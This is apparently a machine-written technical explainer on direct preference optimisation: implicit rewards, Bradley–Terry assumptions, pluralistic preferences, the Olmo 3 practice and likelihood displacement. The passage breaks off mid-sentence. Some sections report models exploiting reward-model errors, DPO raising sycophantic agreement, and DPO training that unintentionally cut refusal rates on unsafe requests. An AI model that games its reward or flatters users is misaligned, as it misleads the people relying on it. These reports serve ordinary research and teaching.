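# Direct preference optimisation: whether it recovers a usable reward, and what happens when users disagree

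## Learning from comparisons between answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trained language model's probabilities still encode a score for every answer, which they called an implicit reward. This raises the questions of whether developers can use the implicit reward as they would an ordinary reward model, and what it measures when the people who made the comparisons wanted different things.

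### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. The model is therefore a rule that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and such a rule is called a policy. Preference training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a language model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers.

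A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as preferred. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. The other gives the same times after three paragraphs on altitude and egg size. A labeller who picks the short answer creates a preference pair. The pair doesn't record how much she preferred that answer or why, and the dataset usually doesn't record who she is.

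A rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether one of them deserves 7.3 or 8.1 out of ten, an example given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. It also found that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores, which would seem to carry more information.

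### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes directly, and makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

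Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the short egg answer has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, the gap is 1, and the chance that a labeller picks the short answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

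Rewards of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%. As Rafailov and colleagues note, two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce exactly the same preferences, so we can't distinguish them however many comparisons we collect. If an egg answer scores 4 and a tax answer scores 2, we therefore can't use those scores to judge which is the better answer to its question.

### RLHF in two stages

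The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the comparisons. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the other, developers choose the parameters $\phi$ that minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, so the loss is small when the model gives the preferred answer a clearly higher score. The reward model is typically a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs a single number. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. Every pair of answers in a ranking was used as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

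In the second stage the developers train the policy to score well. They do not let it chase the score freely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

that is, expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the price. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely carries a charge of 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23, against its reward.

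The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers. Its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those, and a policy trained hard to maximise them will learn to produce answers that are scored too highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse to a single high-scoring answer. The penalty doesn't remove the problem of unreliable scores, however. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting fresh comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model was also trained on the policy's newer answers. On one summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons between the original model's answers. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the fresh comparisons made little difference.

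RLHF is also awkward to run because the policy has to generate answers throughout the second stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy computation and unstable training among the reasons researchers looked for alternatives. DPO keeps the same objective and Bradley–Terry assumption, but fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, with a loss of the same form as the reward model's.

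### Four things to want from a reward

People want to use a reward recovered from comparisons for at least four things: ranking answers that nobody compared in training, measuring how strong a preference is, supervising further training, and representing what a population wants. These uses are easy to confuse because a single number per answer seems suitable for all of them.

Ranking is the easiest to test. Researchers hold back some preference pairs and measure accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on the left-out group, a small drop. Unfamiliar prompts are harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them new,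 each typically with one good answer and three bad ones. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. Some of that drop must come from the format, since guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. But even the best model in the paper, which averaged 84.1%, scored only 66.3% on prompts with a precise constraint such as avoiding the letter "u".

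A perfect ranking can still leave out how much better one answer is than another, which matters when a decision involves risk. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a good outcome and a mediocre one. If the good outcome is only slightly better, it may be wise to play safe, while a strong preference for it could justify a gamble. For instance, if a bad outcome is worth 0 and a mediocre one 1, an even chance of good or bad is better on average than a certain mediocre outcome only if the good outcome is worth more than 2. A value of 1.2 therefore favours playing safe and a value of 5 favours the gamble, although both give the same ranking.

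The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose the other way. A pair that splits 73 to 27 has a reward gap of about 1, and a pair that splits 95 to 5 has a gap of about 3. In practice hardly anyone observes such splits. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor to save money, and a single choice doesn't show how often people would choose the other way. *ResponseRank* points out that the reward model must therefore infer strength by generalising from similar pairs. It proposes also using annotators' response times, because faster choices often go with stronger preferences. Malik and colleagues check for a related fault with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap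 between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

A reward can rank answers accurately and still be poor at supervising further training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They treated an existing reward model as the truth and made a copy that shrank the differences between answers' scores but kept every ranking, so it was 100% accurate. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against the copy, and trained others against ordinary reward models that ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. Training against the perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate reward models did.

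Training of this kind shifts probability towards answers that score above the policy's current average, by an amount that depends on how far above average they are. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, their probabilities barely change, even if the scores rank them correctly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. They prove a lower bound on the time to reach any given improvement that scales as the variance to the power of minus one third, so cutting the variance eightfold doubles the bound. They also put all the rewards on a common scale before training, so the slow training is not just an effect of writing the same rewards in smaller units.

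That same squeezed reward would be ideal for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

I don't conclude from this that accuracy is unimportant in training, and neither do they. Their comparison covers a few passes through the data. With longer training on an inaccurate reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the policy exploits the errors. One public reward model they tested produced the largest spread for every policy and the largest gains in its own score, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward because the model ranked answers poorly.

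The mismatch also occurs outside constructed cases. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models it examined, a higher RewardBench score correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so it isn't safe to choose a training signal by benchmark score alone. DPO's implicit reward therefore has to be tested separately for each use, because it may rank new answers well and still be a poor guide for training another model.

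### When users want different things

So far we have assumed that there is one true reward and that labellers report it with some noise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this did not describe their situation. Their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. They wrote that no one could train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

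Disagreement by itself does not prove that people want different things. Two labellers with identical tastes and a reward gap of 1 would each pick the better answer 73% of the time, and so would agree with each other only about 61% of the time. To separate noise from real differences, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide the population into user types. A user type $u$ is a group of people who share one reward function, $r(x,y;u)$, and each type follows the Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. The preference of the population is then the average of the types' probabilities, weighted by how common each type is:

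$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1;u) - r(x,y_2;u)\big)\Big]$$

The average is taken after the logistic function is applied, and this order affects the result. In the egg example, the three possible answers are a sentence, a paragraph and a page. Half the users want brevity and have rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for these answers. The other half don't mind about length, so their rewards are all equal.

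| Comparison | Users who want brevity | Users who don't mind | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence over paragraph | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Paragraph over page | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Sentence over page | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

No choice of three rewards, one per answer, fits the last column. The two figures of 73% each require a reward gap of about 1, so the gap between the sentence and the page must be about 2. That predicts 88%, but the real figure is 75%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data, even if more data is collected.

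The fitted reward also differs from the average of users' rewards. Averaged over the two halves, the sentence's reward is 1.5 higher than the paragraph's, which would correspond to a preference of 82%, not 73%. Shirali and colleagues argue that this average reward is the natural target for a policy that has to serve everybody. They show that DPO fitted to pooled comparisons instead orders answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.

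We also can't recover the two halves from the 73% alone, because the figure would be the same if everyone mildly preferred the sentence, with a gap of 1.

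## The 2023 derivation: how a policy encodes a reward

For any reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier researchers with deriving it. They rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then fitted the policy directly to people's comparisons.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose we know the reward $r(x,y)$ of every answer. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so we can write the whole RLHF objective as a single average:

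$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. We can also write $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ and gather all the terms into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

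The denominator is positive for every answer, but its values don't generally add up to 1, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Their total is the partition function, $Z(x)$, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

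The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The partition function $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1:

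| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to $Z$ = 2.79, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. This policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32 for moving away from the reference, so it scores 1.03 on the objective. Staying at the reference would score 0.70. Always giving answer C would get the full reward of 2, but with a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, it would score only 0.39.

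With β at 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is small, and C gets 99.99% of the probability. With β at 5, the optimal probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, close to their starting values.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

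The last column of the table fits this, since each log ratio is the answer's reward minus 1.03, the logarithm of 2.79. So someone with only the two sets of probabilities could work out that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and C's is 1 higher than B's.

With a real language model we can't calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by noting that we never need it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so subtraction removes it:

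$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

For C against B this is σ(0.97 + 0.03), or 73%, which is what the true rewards of 2 and 1 would give.

DPO puts the policy we are training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and chooses its parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Writing the implicit reward as $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the loss is

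$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the score. The same steps work when labellers rank several answers at once, because $Z(x)$ cancels there too.

Training needs only the log probabilities of answers already in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. DPO keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference, while classic RLHF keeps four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, covering work up to September 2025). DPO can also keep just one. In the DPO runs in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the initial model calculates all the reference probabilities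 before the first update, so the reference model isn't needed after that.

### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the final bracket raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other.

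The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability under the current implicit reward that the labeller would prefer the rejected answer. At the start, the policy is the same as the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to about 0.05 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, leaving the pair with little further effect, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

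β scales the whole step, and it also affects the weight. With β at 1, the preferred answer's log ratio has to be 3 higher than the other's to produce a reward gap of 3. With β at 0.1, it has to be 30 higher. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference before a pair stops influencing it, just as a small KL penalty would in RLHF.

Rafailov and colleagues showed what can happen without the weight by trying unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. Log probabilities have no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep falling as the model makes a rejected answer less likely, long after the pair is in the right order.

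### Which rewards a policy can encode

Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can't distinguish them, and Rafailov and colleagues show that they also lead to the same optimal policy. Adding 100 to every reward in the example would multiply every entry in the fourth column by exp(100), and dividing by the new total would again give 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

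The main theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. It assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it leaves the reward in the same class. By the formula above, the new reward equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model.

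Each class also contains only one such reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differed by some $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y \mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y \mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every answer $y$. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so summing over all answers gives $\exp(f(x)/\beta) = 1$, and $f(x)$ must be zero.

Writing the reward as a log ratio therefore doesn't restrict DPO in principle, since it can still represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can describe. DPO can't determine the constant added to the true reward for each prompt. An explicit reward model trained on comparisons can't determine it either, but DPO's implicit reward sets the constant to a particular value that depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given the three answers in the example equal probabilities, the implicit rewards would have been the true rewards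 minus 1.31 instead of minus 1.03.

Answer B has an implicit reward of −0.03 because its true reward, 1, is slightly below the 1.03 at which an answer's probability would have stayed the same. The negative value doesn't make it a bad answer. Only the differences in implicit reward between answers to the same prompt reflect people's preferences, and the size of those differences is meaningful only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log ratio of a whole answer is also the sum of its tokens' log ratios, which is why later researchers have tried to use log ratios to score individual steps of reasoning.

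In the ideal case, β doesn't change these differences. Suppose people's choices follow the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and we train with β = 0.5. The best-fitting policy is then 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and neighbouring log ratios are 2 apart. Multiplying by 0.5 gives reward gaps of 1 again. The preference data fix the reward's scale, and β controls how strongly the policy acts on it.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the constant to explain why proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, can be unstable. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but leaving it in can make the gradient estimates very noisy. Developers can train another network to estimate this term, but that network may also be hard to train.

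### When the recovery is exact

The theorem guarantees that some policy encodes the true reward. Whether training produces that policy depends on the people, the data, the model and the optimiser.

The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with one reward for everybody. The users who disagreed about how long an answer about eggs should be violated this assumption.

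The comparisons also have to connect the answers. Suppose labellers compare A with B many times but never see C. Perfect training would make B 1.63 times as likely as A, but the loss would be equally low whether C had a probability of 5% or 90%. C's implicit reward would be −1.39 at 5% and 1.50 at 90%. Real datasets contain only a handful of answers to each prompt, so the implicit reward of any new answer depends on how the network generalises. The number of labels also matters, because if one labeller compares A with B once and picks B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so the gap has no finite best estimate.

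The policy must be able to express the optimal distribution. The derivation optimises over all possible distributions, but a language model has a limited number of parameters, which it shares across all prompts. This restriction can make the recovered reward wrong, even when there are only three possible answers.

Finally, training has to reach the lowest possible loss. Developers often stop well before that because the model's other abilities start to get worse.

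Like DPO, RLHF's reward model needs choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model and comparisons that are connected. But RLHF fits the reward and trains the policy in separate steps, so a developer can do one well and the other badly. DPO uses one network for both, so any limit on what the policy can express also limits the reward.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which parts of the theory had support in 2023.

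In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone from their first few words, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the six pairs from each opening, 150,000 pairs in total. They then made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, and measured the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It even did better than a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

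DPO and PPO have the same objective, so this result is good evidence that DPO optimised it more efficiently in that setting. It is weaker evidence about recovering a reward, because the more positive continuation always won. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from noise in the labels, and these labels had none, so they could show only the order of the continuations.

For summarisation, DPO used an existing set of human preferences to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that others had already tuned on people's summaries of Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the untuned model, while DPO's performance dropped much less.

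People compared the two directly and chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, in about 270 judgments. If we treat those judgments as independent, the margin of error is roughly six points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked for a summary without irrelevant details, but only 47% when asked simply which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it matched human choices more closely, and because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

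Both models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the original ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. This was an early sign that DPO could handle a new kind of input, but it comes from one pair of models on one dataset.

For dialogue, the researchers used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They had no suitable reference model, so they trained Pythia on the preferred answers alone to make one. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved on the preferred answers in the dataset and did about as well as best-of-N sampling with 128 answers. The experiment didn't compare DPO directly with RLHF, because the researchers couldn't get a public PPO model to do better than untuned Pythia. They treated the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute.

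The paper acknowledges GPT-4's weaknesses as a judge. In one example, the prompt was "what is 7 plus 2". The dataset's preferred answer was 11, while the DPO model answered 9 and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 called 11 accurate.

All three experiments tested answers the policy wrote, and none used the implicit reward to score answers from other sources. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model, and whether a DPO model could usefully label new data for its own training.

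### How developers use DPO now

Some of the most detailed public evidence about current practice comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. After general training, the main chat and reasoning models each go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. For open-ended chat, which a program can't check in this way, a language model scores the answers. The institute's previous models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also went through DPO and RLVR after supervised fine-tuning.

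DPO and reinforcement learning were once alternatives, but they complement each other in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 70.1 over ten benchmarks. Adding DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, RLVR alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR to 74.1. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller gaps could be partly chance. Xiao and colleagues recommend RLHF over DPO for complex reasoning because DPO compares whole answers and penalises a long argument for a single wrong step. Yet most of the Olmo 3 model's gains from DPO were in mathematics and code.

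The preference pairs have also changed. For the reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without a person or judge comparing them. In a test on an earlier version of the model, further supervised training on the larger model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the contrast within a pair matters more than how good either answer is.

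For the two answers in such a pair, the odds that the first came from the larger model depend on how likely each model was to write each answer. Those odds fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly if an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the larger model divided by its probability under the smaller one. So even with perfect training, the implicit reward would measure how much more typical an answer is of Qwen3 32B than of Qwen3 0.6B, which may correlate with quality but isn't a record of anyone's preferences.

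DPO can also pass on unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree too readily with a user's claims. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated after RLVR. Training only on the pairs from a large and a small model gave a higher rate than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

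Olmo 3's non-reasoning models use both kinds of pair, about 125,000 of each, plus 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. At first, using better models to write the answers and a newer GPT model to judge them brought no improvement over the older data, probably because both answers in a pair were now good. Results improved when the developers made sure to include answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Preferred answers also tended to be much longer than rejected ones, so the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

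Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving or fell after training on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising for longer. Ettinger and colleagues therefore chose the amount of data by experiment rather than aiming for the lowest possible loss.

Olmo 3 uses a length-normalised version of the 2023 loss, which divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens before comparing the two answers. It sets β to 5. Suppose a 200-token answer has a log ratio of 10 and a 50-token answer has a log ratio of 5. The original implicit reward ranks the long answer higher. The length-normalised scores are 5 × 10/200 = 0.25 and 5 × 5/50 = 0.5, so the short answer ranks higher. Anyone using such a model as a reward model has to use the length-normalised score, because that is the score its training fitted.

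*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model family, compares the original loss with the length-normalised one. It also tests online DPO, which makes new pairs from the model's own answers during training, and combinations of online and offline training.

To recover the implicit reward from Olmo 3, a researcher needs the model saved immediately after DPO and the supervised model from which DPO started, both of which the Allen Institute has published. The finished model's probabilities no longer encode only what the model learned from DPO, because the reinforcement learning that follows uses a different reward and has no KL penalty.

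## What training does to the probability of preferred answers

DPO training can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, if the rejected one loses proportionally more.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.10 each. After training, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.005. Their log ratios are −0.7 and −3.0, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2.3, and with β at 1 the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the preferred answer is half as likely as before. The gap and the loss would have been the same if the two probabilities had moved to 0.50 and 0.05.

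The combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.80 to 0.945 in the first outcome and falls to 0.45 in the second. The loss has no term for these answers, so the harm in the first outcome depends on which of them became more likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement". They count it as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it in the simplest setting, they had models say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt.

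When the largest model, Llama 3 8B, was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. This did little harm, because the tokens that became more likely were mostly other ways of writing the same word, such as "yes" in lower case. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Earlier researchers had attributed this fall in the preferred answer's probability, called displacement, to limited model capacity, long answers or training on many examples at once. None of these is necessary, since displacement also happens with one prompt and one-word answers.

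The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on one pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for how strongly a word affirms or denies and the second for how ordinary it is as a reply. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the state moves by the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (1, 1).

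| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving towards "Yes". Training has correctly ranked "No" above "Never" by a wide margin. But with β at 1, the implicit reward is now 1.7 for "Yes" and −0.3 for "No", so using it to score answers would rank "Yes" above "No", the labeller's choice. Displacement therefore affects the recovered reward as well as what the model writes.

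With longer answers, the model's internal states at each token also play a part. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these states over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair, which they call CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Roughly, the first term measures how much pushing down the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's, and the second measures how much pushing up the preferred answer's probability raises it. The researchers sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of preferred answers, while the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer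 into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked refusals as preferred to non-refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Two refusals of the same request are similar, much as "No" and "Never" are. The training lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on requests held back from training.

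When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores were kept, refusal rates rose instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Pal and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in *Smaug* (2024), which adds a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability, as supervised fine-tuning does. When Razin and colleagues added a supervised term of this kind, it prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. However, it uses all the data, while filtering discards at least 85%.

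The refusal experiment is an extreme case because so many of its pairs contained two nearly identical answers. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general chat training, where DPO does improve benchmark scores. They advise using pairs with clearly different answers. This fits what the Olmo 3 developers found in 2025, when better data brought no gain until they included answers from weaker models, though that doesn't show that displacement had prevented the gain.

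Some fall is also to be expected. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers are roughly what the reference model would write. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the average log ratio of such answers is then approximately

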